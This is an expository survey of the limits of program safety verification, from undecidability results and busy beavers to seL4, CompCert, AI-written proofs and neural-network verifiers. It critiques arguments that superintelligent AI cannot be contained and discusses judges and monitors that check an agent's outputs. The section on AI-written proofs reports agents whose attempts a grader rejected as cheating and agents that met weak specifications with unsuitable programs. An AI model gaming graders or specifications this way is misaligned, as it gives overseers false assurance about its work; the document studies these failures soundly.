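Pérez-Acle calls a set of rules for certifying programs a rulebook if a program can check its certificates. He shows that every sound rulebook for safety fails to certify some safe program, and that one can write this program down from the rulebook's checker.

Let q be a program that contains a copy of the checker and can read its own code. It searches through all possible certificates for one that certifies q as safe, and does X if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, q would find it and do X, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for q. The search never ends and q never does X, so q is safe even though the rulebook cannot certify it.

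q is longer than the checker by a fixed number of bits. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each q was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker. That made q several times longer than these checkers, so the two are similar in length only when the checker is large. Adding q to the rulebook as a special case covers q, but the enlarged rulebook omits another program of the same kind.

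### Time limits and finite machines

Whether a program stays safe for T steps is decidable, because a checker can run the program for that long. But as in Blum's result about halting within a time limit, no checker that is right about every program can be much faster in the worst case. For any checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on its own code to predict whether it will do X within T steps, then does the opposite. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within T steps, its answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about T steps on that program, apart from a factor that depends on how efficiently one program can simulate another.

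Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, with step limits from 8 to 1,024. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The others were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit. The program written against that checker did X three steps after the halfway point.

Real computers have finite memory, so halting and safety are decidable for them in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for that many steps without halting or doing anything unsafe, it has repeated a state and will repeat the same loop forever. But 2³⁰⁰ is more than 10⁹⁰, so nobody can run this check even for a machine with 300 bits.

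These lower bounds apply only to checkers that must give a correct answer for every program. A faster checker can return no answer in some cases, and a proof about a particular program need not examine each state individually.

### Random programs

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, to see how often short tests fail on programs not designed to defeat them. He excluded those whose behaviour he could not establish. About 1.6 percent were unsafe.

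A test that ran each program for 8 steps found every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2 percent of those with 24 instructions. For the 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

Running the confidentiality test for longer did not remove all its errors. At every limit from 64 steps up, it wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of compliant programs, depending on their length. At the longest limit, 4,096 steps, all 5,434 wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so one run had published more than the other whenever the test stopped. A test that compared only the part both runs had published would accept these programs, but it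 would also accept a program that publishes something for one value and nothing for the other.

These figures suggest that a random program that commits a violation usually does so early in its run. They are weak evidence about programs that people write, which may wait a month before running a scheduled task, and no evidence about programs designed to defeat the test.

### Particular programs can have proofs

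Undecidability applies only to infinite collections of programs. For any single program, one of two procedures, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", gives the correct answer to whether it is safe. As in Franzen's example of the short truths of arithmetic, the difficulty is knowing which procedure is correct, and a proof can settle that.

Consider a program that starts at 0, keeps adding 2, and does X if it ever reaches an odd number. It runs forever, so no test can cover the whole run. But 0 is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so the program never does X. The proof uses an invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

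For some short programs, nobody knows whether a proof of safety exists. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does X if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. In a test, it ran for a million steps without doing X. A similar program for the false claim that every square is below one million did X at step 1,001.

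Research on busy beavers shows how far proofs about individual programs can go. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols, starting on a blank tape. No program can compute BB(n) for every n. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to illustrate how hard it would be to contain a superintelligence. They noted that the longest-running five-state machine known to halt took 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 others seemed to run forever, though no one had proved it.

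Researchers have proved in Rocq whether each five-state machine halts. Their proof shows that BB(5) is 47,176,870, so any five-state machine that runs for more steps than that never halts. According to the July 2026 edition of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research digest, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of this proof into Lean, and the two remaining cases were complete by 25 July.

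### A safe program with no proof in T

For any consistent theory T that has a proof checker and contains enough arithmetic, we can write a safe program that T cannot prove safe. The program searches the proofs in T for one that ends in 0 = 1, and does something unsafe only if it finds one. Since T is consistent, no such proof exists, so the program is safe. But to prove this, T would have to prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot.

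bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes another example, a machine that stops if it finds a proof in T that it never stops. This is essentially Pérez-Acle's program q, with "T proves that the program is safe" as the rulebook.

A stronger theory can prove these programs safe, just as it can prove that T is consistent. For every safe program, some sound theory proves it safe, because one can add the statement that the program is safe as an axiom. This helps only if people have some independent reason to believe that statement.

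Such programs can be fairly small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a Turing machine with 215 states that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. ZFC cannot prove it either, because adding the axiom of choice does not change which machines can be proved to run forever. If ZFC proves no false existence claims, it also cannot prove that the machine halts.

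*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine of this kind, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest known had 432 states. Four successively smaller machines followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, ending with Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine. The last three have proof files for Rocq, and their creators used AI models to find the machines, to formalise the results, or both.

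ZF also cannot prove the value of BB(215). *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) explains that knowing this value would settle whether ZF is consistent, since a 215-state machine that runs for more than BB(215) steps will never halt. BusyBeaverWiki gives six states as the smallest size at which ZF might fail to prove the busy beaver number, because the proof for five states uses only methods available in ZF. Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF fails by 20 states.

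### Arguments that AI systems cannot be verified

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They consider a program called HaltHarm, which runs a given Turing machine on a given input and harms humans if the machine halts. A procedure that could decide which programs cause harm could also decide whether any Turing machine halts on a given input, which is impossible. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and can harm humans, and conclude that containing it is not computable.

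This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment, under which the controller must stop the system whenever it would cause harm and let it act in all other cases. The theorem does not rule out a controller that also stops some harmless actions.

The proof needs a system whose harmful action can depend on the result of an arbitrary computation. The ability to simulate any Turing machine is not enough to make a system dangerous or unpredictable in this way. A program can simulate every instruction of HaltHarm and print the result without harming anyone, as long as nothing connects the simulated action to a real one.

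Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would have the state of the world as its input. They may be right about what engineers can achieve, but their conclusion does not follow from the undecidability of halting.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to finite machines. He concedes that one can in principle check a single finite system, but argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn into. He applies Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no program can list the formulas that are true in all finite interpretations.

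Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when there is no limit on the size of the interpretations. If an AI system rewrites itself within a fixed amount of memory, all its later versions are states of the same finite machine, so checking that machine covers them all. The check may take far too long, however. If the system can keep acquiring memory, there may be no limit on size, and the theorem becomes relevant.

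Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. This is false as a claim about individual systems. Suppose each version of a program prints its version number and then replaces itself with a copy whose number is one higher. The program's behaviour keeps changing, but a short proof by induction shows that no version ever does X. The theorem rules out only a procedure that decides, for every self-modifying program, whether it will still be safe after the next change.

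Hasan (2026) describes a different kind of limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, an AI system's output and a policy as a single string x, and proves that, for large enough n, a sound theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n".

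If T proved that some x has complexity greater than n, a program could search T's proofs until it found such a proof and then print x. The program would need only a fixed amount of code and about log n more bits to specify n. For large n, this is far fewer than n bits, so x could not have complexity greater than n.

Hasan wrongly concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. Suppose x ends with the system's output, and the policy requires only that the last digit be 0. T can prove compliance in every compliant case by checking that digit, however complex the rest of x is. T cannot prove that x is complex, but a verifier does not need to prove that.

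Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. That is reasonable advice, but if his conclusion were correct, some compliant outputs would have no such proof in T.

### What a better search can change

Kang and Kim prove that using an AI model doesn't change what is decidable, even if the model is much better than earlier methods at finding proofs or ways to attack a program. They consider a system in which a model proposes candidates, a checker tests each one, and the system answers "no" if none passes before it reaches a limit.

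When such a system answers "yes", it has found a candidate that passes the check, so the answer is correct. But if the underlying question is undecidable, the system wrongly answers "no" in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, we could add a list of corrections and obtain a program that decides the question. This argument requires only that a program can compute the model's proposals and the limit, so it applies to any trained model that runs on a computer.

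A search for attacks using this method would therefore pass infinitely many unsafe programs, and a search for safety proofs would miss infinitely many that exist. Removing the limit avoids wrong answers, but the search may then never end. Randomness doesn't help either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised procedure could classify every program correctly with probability at least two thirds, a deterministic one could classify every program correctly.

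A better model can still find more answers within the same limit. The September edition of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a marked increase in the number of six-state machines researchers had settled, largely because of AI solvers.

### Designing programs so that their safety has a proof

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can verify every AI system. They propose building systems from components and operations already proved safe, and ensuring that the resulting system always halts. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size, so it always halts. If the input has L bits, one could check all 2ᴸ possible inputs, although this is rarely practical.

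This argument depends on the fixed input size. Consider a program that, on input n, runs M for n steps and does X if M has halted by then. It halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs exactly when M runs forever. Without a limit on input size, safety can therefore be undecidable even for programs that always halt.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a practical alternative that avoids checking all the inputs. A second program, the judge, checks each output as the system runs and replaces any that fails with one known to pass. Every output then satisfies the judge, provided that the model and the judge both halt. The judge may still not represent what people want, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.

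The guarantee can also fail when someone runs the model in a loop to make an agent. A judge that approves each payment below $100 will not stop an agent from making a thousand such payments unless the judge also considers the total. The loop may never end, so there may be no final result for the judge to evaluate. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the total number of steps, or using a design that always reaches one of a few final states that people have examined.

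A gatekeeper can also reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can always reach a verdict, accept every program it must accept and reject every unsafe one if and only if some decidable set contains all the programs it must accept and no unsafe ones. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, takes this cautious approach and admits a program only if it can establish that the program is safe. Proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof for the gatekeeper to check, also excludes some safe programs.

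Simple rules can reject many safe models. In an exhaustive study of small finite models, Pérez-Acle accepted a model as safe only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. This rule accepted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

If X is a recognisable instruction, it is often better to change the program than to reject it. Replacing every instruction to do X with an instruction to stop gives a program that provably never does X, and the proof is easy. If the original was safe, the new program behaves exactly the same way, because the original never reached those instructions. Even the program that searches for a contradiction in T therefore has an equivalent that T can prove safe, although T cannot prove that the two are equivalent.

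A monitor that intercepts X while the program runs has the same effect, as long as the program cannot do X without going through it. Kang and Kim point out that if there are too many possible routes to list, this condition is itself a universal claim that needs a proof. They recommend designing a system that contains an AI agent so that it is proved safe before anyone deploys it, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

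## How are programs proved safe, and what do the proofs leave out?

To prove that a program never does something forbidden, people usually look for an invariant. Most known faults in verified software were in code that no theorem covered, in assumptions about hardware and tools, or in specifications that were too weak.

### Finding an invariant

The earlier program starts at 0 and keeps adding 2. Suppose its value, x, must never equal 7. We can't prove this by showing that every step preserves "x is not 7", because if x is 5, the next step makes it 7. The program never reaches 5, but a proof about a single step can assume only the proposed invariant, and "x is not 7" allows 5.

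The property "x is even" works because it is true at the start, every step preserves it, and it excludes 7. A machine can check these three conditions immediately. The hard part is thinking of "x is even". One mechanical method starts from the requirement and keeps excluding values that lead to trouble. To keep x away from 7, it has to exclude 5, then 3, then 1. If x can only be 0 or a positive whole number, the method stops there, and "x is none of 1, 3, 5 and 7" is an invariant. If x can also be negative, the method has to exclude −1, −3, −5 and so on without end.

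Whether a property is an invariant also depends on how we model arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers, "x is never negative" is another invariant of this program. But Java's 32-bit integers wrap round, so in a Java version x would go from 2,147,483,646 to −2,147,483,648. "x is never negative" would then no longer be an invariant, though "x is even" still would be.

### From an annotated program to formulas

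In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced a notation for claims about parts of programs. The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true when the code C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. His rule for assignments works backwards from Q, replacing the variable with the expression assigned to it. For x to be even after "x := x + 2", x + 2 must be even before it. His rule for loops uses an invariant, a statement I that each pass through the loop preserves. If I is true before the loop starts, then when the loop ends, I is still true and the loop's condition is false.

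For example, a program can add up the numbers from 1 to n by setting i and s to 0 and then, as long as i < n, adding 1 to i and adding the new i to s. The specification is that if n is not negative, s ends up as n(n + 1)/2. The programmer annotates the loop with the invariant "2s = i(i + 1) and i ≤ n". A tool called a verification condition generator then applies Hoare's rules and outputs three formulas.

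| What the formula establishes | Formula |
|---|---|
| The invariant is true at the start | If n ≥ 0, then 2 × 0 = 0 × (0 + 1) and 0 ≤ n |
| Each pass preserves it | If 2s = i(i + 1) and i < n, then 2(s + i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2) and i + 1 ≤ n |
| It gives the result at the end | If 2s = i(i + 1), i ≤ n and i is not less than n, then 2s = n(n + 1) |

None of these formulas contains a loop, so proving them takes only arithmetic. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, send such formulas to an SMT solver, which combines a SAT solver with procedures for arithmetic and other theories. A proof assistant such as Lean instead needs a proof of each formula. Solvers save a lot of work, but users have to trust the solver and the tool around it. A solver may also fail to verify a correct program. The second formula multiplies unknown whole numbers, and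 no program can decide every statement of that kind.

Generating the formulas inside a proof assistant used to be slow for large programs. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers reported preliminary results for Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier that runs inside Lean. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny, but after they moved it to a new framework, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

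A Hoare triple restricts a program's final result only if the program finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies every requirement on its final result. Proving that a loop ends takes a separate argument. In the example, n − i is a positive whole number whenever the loop continues, and each pass reduces it by 1, so the loop must end.

### What Hoare's rules can prove

The triple {true} C {false} means that C never finishes, because no final state can satisfy "false". If a checkable system proved every true triple, a program could use it to list all the programs that never halt, which is impossible.

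Stephen Cook showed in 1978 that this gap does not come from Hoare's rules. The rules prove every true triple about programs built from assignments, conditionals and loops if we may use any true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, whether or not anyone can prove it. Logicians call this property relative completeness.

Cook's theorem requires a language that can express the conditions that hold partway through a program. Suppose we run the adding program twice, storing the results in s and t, and want to prove that s = t. Presburger arithmetic can express s = t, but it has no multiplication, so it cannot express the condition the proof needs after the first run, that s = n(n + 1)/2. Arithmetic with addition and multiplication can express every condition needed, because it can encode whole runs of a program as numbers.

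To verify such programs automatically, a tool must therefore find the invariants and prove the resulting formulas. No procedure always succeeds at either task, but a tool that gets stuck doesn't need more rules about programs.

Edmund Clarke proved in 1979 that no sound system of Hoare's kind is relatively complete for languages that combine recursion, global variables, procedures defined inside other procedures, procedures passed as inputs to other procedures, and the usual convention that a name refers to whatever it meant where the programmer wrote it.

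His argument uses variables that can each hold only finitely many values, so a program can decide every statement about the data by trying all the values. If a relatively complete system existed, a program could use it to list every true triple of the form {true} C {false}, and therefore every program C that never finishes. Halting would then be decidable. But halting is undecidable for these languages even with finite data, because a chain of unfinished procedure calls can serve as unlimited memory. The argument fails for simple loops, since a program with finite data and no procedures has only finitely many states.

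A better solver for statements about the data cannot close Clarke's gap, because the missing information is about the unfinished calls. Verifier designers can restrict the language, or use a richer logic that can also describe what a procedure does when it is passed to another procedure.

### Checking code from someone else

George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code in 1996 for computers that run programs from untrusted suppliers. The supplier has to find the proof, and the host only has to check it:

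1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may access only its own memory.
2. The supplier sends the machine code together with its invariants and a proof.
3. The host generates the verification conditions from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes them.
4. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code at full speed, with no further safety checks.

If someone alters the code in transit, the verification conditions usually change and the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code also satisfies the policy. The host doesn't need to trust the supplier's compiler or prover, but it must trust its own generator and checker. The proof shows only that the code satisfies the policy. Necula and Lee used the example of packet filters, which are programs that select network packets. A filter that discards every packet could still satisfy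 a policy about memory.

The eBPF verifier in Linux does the analysis on the host instead, so the supplier sends no proof. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each register can hold. These are simple invariants that it can compute without help. It rejects the program if it cannot establish that every memory access is safe or if the analysis takes too many steps.

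Suppose a program reads a number a between 0 and 15, sets b to 15 − a, and looks up entry a + b in a table whose entries run from 0 to 15. The lookup is safe because a + b is always 15. But an analysis that tracks a and b separately finds only that each is between 0 and 15, so it rejects the program because their sum could be as large as 30. The programmer can get the program accepted by adding a test that stops it if a + b exceeds 15, although that never happens. A better analysis would accept more safe programs, but not all of them, because safety is undecidable.

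The verifier has had bugs. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that it computed wrong ranges for some 32-bit operations, and he used the mistake to gain full control of a Linux machine. With proof-carrying code, if a supplier's tool made the same mistake, a correct checker would reject the resulting proof.

### seL4 and CompCert

People have also proved much larger programs correct, including seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system kernel that leaves services such as file storage to ordinary programs. (An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed in France. The figures for seL4 come mainly from Heiser's *seL4* (2026), and those for CompCert's size and effort are Leroy's from 2009.

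| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Main property proved | The C code does only what its specification allows | The assembly code behaves as the C source program does |
| Proof assistant | Isabelle | Rocq |
| Code in the early proof | 8,500 lines of C | About 6,000 lines |
| Early proof | 200,000 lines | About 32,000 lines |
| Effort | 11 person-years | About 3 person-years |
| Main assumptions | Assembly code, boot code, cache management, hardware | Models of C and the processor, calls to outside routines, assembler and linker |
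| Current use | Drones, electric cars, national security systems | Aircraft software |

The specification of seL4 describes what each request to the kernel does. Because the C code does only what the specification allows, people can prove further properties from the specification without reading the code. The seL4 team has proved that the specification enforces integrity (programs can't change data without permission), availability (they can't block one another's access to resources) and confidentiality (they can't learn one another's data without permission).

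Confidentiality needed extra care because it is defined by comparing several runs. If a specification lets a program print either 0 or 1, an implementation that always prints a secret bit still satisfies it. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the specification.

The proof about the C code would be of little use if the compiler introduced errors. seL4's developers use GCC, a large unverified compiler, and a separate tool proves that the compiled code has the meaning the proof gives to the C code. This works only on some processors.

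seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. For Arm processors it includes about 340 lines of assembly code, and there are about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The proof also assumes that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel, and the confidentiality proof ignores anything a program could learn by measuring time.

Heiser writes that seL4's proofs have grown to well over a million lines, but in March 2026 they still covered only configurations that use a single processor core. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) reports that the functional correctness proof has since been extended to a version for real-time systems on 64-bit RISC-V processors, and that this work exposed several faults, which the release fixes. The announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the confidentiality proof for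 64-bit Arm processors is also finished.

Extending this approach to a mainstream operating system would take a great deal of work. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. At that rate, verifying a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take around 1,100 person-years, and mainstream systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Engineers can instead run untrusted software on top of seL4 and rely on the kernel to isolate it.

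CompCert's theorem applies only to source programs whose behaviour the C standard defines, and only when the compiler produces output. A compiler that reported an error for every program would satisfy the theorem, so users need other evidence that CompCert is useful. According to its manual, CompCert accepts almost all of standard C, and on 64-bit Arm processors the code it generates runs about 90 percent as fast as code from GCC at a low optimisation level. In March 2026 it was approved for avionics software on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. According to CompCert's news page, this was the first time that using a compiler had counted towards the certification of critical avionics software.

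*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where errors could still lead to wrong code. One source is calls to outside routines. A proof may treat such a routine as a mathematical function, but a routine that keeps data between calls may return different outputs for the same input.

### What went wrong outside the proofs

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr published tests of C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes their conclusion that it had no faults in its middle stages, where a compiler optimises the program. They found such faults in every other compiler they tested.

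They did find faults in the front end, which reads the source code and which nobody had verified at the time. Another fault came from CompCert's formal description of PowerPC processors, which omitted the lower limit of −32,768 on an instruction field. CompCert put −44,432 in that field, and the assembler rejected the instruction even though it was correct according to the proof.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems in which several computers have to keep their data consistent even if messages arrive late or go missing. They found 16 faults, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in verification tools, and three were in specifications. One specification, for example, did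 not require the system to carry out each request exactly once.

seL4 has a similar record. seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009, although there have been defects in every kind of unverified code around it. This is the developers' own account, but the kernel has been in use for more than a decade and its code is public.

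The proofs do not rule out every crash in seL4. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough access rights could crash the kernel by asking it to perform a cache operation on a page of memory that was no longer in use. Every version before the July 2026 release had this fault, including verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache operations work. Release 17.0.0 later followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the issues it fixed.

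AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs of lean-zip, a compression library in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original data. This theorem would also hold if compressing and decompressing both left the data unchanged, but other proofs cover the compression format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on kirancodes.me, describes an attempt to break the library. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI testing agent would not know the code was verified, then let it work over a weekend. In more than 105 million runs with generated input, the agent found no memory faults in the application code, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

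One was in Lean's runtime, which reserved n + 24 bytes to store n bytes. It did the addition in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write past the end of them. A 156-byte ZIP file with its data size falsely given as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This part reserved the amount of memory stated in the file without checking it against the file's actual size, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and stop. The agents had proved no theorems about this part, so the fault violated no specification.

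These cases are strong evidence that proofs remove faults from the code they cover. They also suggest directing testing at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test this boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 faults they had found.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Verified software has remained rare because proofs take so much effort to write, and AI systems are reducing that effort. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Together, the models solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model solved 30.9 percent in Verus and 17.9 percent in Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning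 and Recursive Inference* (2026).

Dafny's rate is higher partly because its solver does some of the proving. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 percent of 77 tasks in Dafny, 24.7 percent of the same tasks in Verus and 7.8 percent in Lean. The paper's own system, built to search for Lean proofs, solved 62.3 percent of the tasks in Lean.

The rates depend heavily on how much of the work people have already done.

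| Test | What the AI system has to write | Who wrote the specifications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, with the AxDafny system | Proof hints for an existing program | Supplied with the programs | 92.7% |
| Vericoding benchmark, Dafny | Program and proof | Taken from existing collections, or translated or written by AI | 82% for all models together |
| Vero | Programs and proofs for a whole repository | Drafted by AI agents, reviewed by people | 27 of 43 repositories |
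| VeriGen-C, three sets of C problems | Specification and program | The AI system | 44.5%, 80.0% and 58.7% |
| VeriContest, end to end | Specification, program and proof | The AI system | 5.51% |

*AxDafny* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro for the result in the first row (725 of 782 programs) and let the model try again after seeing the verifier's error messages.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that are closer to real software. They contain 2,705 specifications across 43 repositories, and a repository counts as solved only if the agent proves all of its specifications within 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27 repositories, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications, but the unproved ones in a repository often depended on the same few invariants, which it had not found. The grader also rejected some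 of GPT-5.5's attempts as cheating.

In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler and slower one. Their programs were correct because the specifications did not mention speed, but they would not have suited someone who needed a fast program.

Larger projects still combine AI with human experts. Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify the part of the smart-contract language Move that prevents unsafe use of references to data. According to Lean's developers, the proof is 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies needed human insight.

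AI systems score much lower when they start from an ordinary English description and have to write the specification as well. VeriContest, which *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes, has 946 Rust programming problems with expert-reviewed specifications. It tests a model's specification by checking that it accepts correct outputs and rejects altered ones. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports that on the problems from the website LeetCode, GPT-5.5 completed the whole task 5.51 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 1.88 percent. For C programs, *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) reports the much higher rates in the table with a system called VeriGen-C. A program counts as a success only if the proof succeeds and the specification matches the original requirement, because counting successful proofs alone would overstate the results.

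An AI system that writes its own specification can make the proof easy by requiring too little. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions in a sample they checked by hand. Some came from faulty AI translations, and others from incomplete specifications written by people.

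Ye and colleagues let agents report impossible specifications by proving that no program can meet a specification or that several contradict one another. This exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. The method can't detect a specification that asks for too little, because such a specification is easy to meet, so people still compared each one with the intended behaviour.

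## Which properties of neural networks can be proved and checked?

A program can often prove that a neural network with fixed weights maps every input in one region to an output in another, if simple inequalities describe both regions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool in this annual competition settled 94 percent of 3,373 questions about whether a network has such a property. Some tools also produce certificates that a separate program can check. But nearly all these proofs are about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its calculations.

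A network of this kind is a finite formula. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The formula has no loops, so a proof about it needs no loop invariant.

The tools, called verifiers, search for a counterexample, which is an input in the first region whose output falls outside the second. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but showing that none exists takes more work.

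### A proof by cases

The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has one input and two ReLU units, and its output never exceeds 1. A unit is active if its input is at least 0, in which case it outputs that input, and inactive if its input is at most 0, in which case it outputs 0. There are four combinations of active and inactive units, and the network is linear in each.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output |
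|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x |
| Active | Active | x ≥ 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| Inactive | Active | None, since x would have to be both at most 0 and at least 1 | |

A verifier has to refute y > 1 in each case. For the second row, let a and b be the outputs of the two units. If y were greater than 1, all of these would be true:

- y − 1 > 0 (the supposed violation)
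- 1 − x ≥ 0 (the second unit is inactive)
- x − a = 0 (the first unit is active)
- b = 0 (the second unit is inactive)
- a − b − y = 0 (the definition of the output)

If we add the five left-hand sides, everything cancels and we get 0 > 0. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers in the sum, which here are all 1. A checker multiplies, adds and confirms the contradiction without searching. By Farkas's lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The certificate for the whole network is a tree that splits on the units, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

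A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ cases. The competition includes networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 units, which allows more than 10⁹⁰ cases.

### How hard is it to find a violation?

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. This means the problem is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. It is in NP because a list of the active units can serve as a certificate. Once that list is fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, and an algorithm can solve them efficiently.

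Translating the earlier clauses over p and q into a network shows why the question is so hard. Let p and q be inputs between 0 and 1. When both are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − p − q) is 1 if the clause "p or q" is false and 0 if it is true, and the other three clauses have similar terms. To exclude values in between, we add the term p − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise, and a matching term for q. The network that sums all these terms can output 0 exactly when the four clauses can all be true.

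Guy Katz and colleagues published the result in 2017. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found flaws in both halves of their proof and repaired them. It also showed that the problem stays NP-complete when weights and constants take only three values. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) showed that the problem is in NP for every activation function made of straight pieces. Since deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, NP would equal coNP if every safe network had a short certificate, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out.

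**Smooth activation functions.** The sigmoid function, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and tanh involve exponentials, which Tarski's decision procedure for the real numbers does not cover. Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers stays decidable with the exponential function added, and the question is still open. *Verisig* (2018) showed that questions about sigmoid networks translate into this larger theory, so they are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true.

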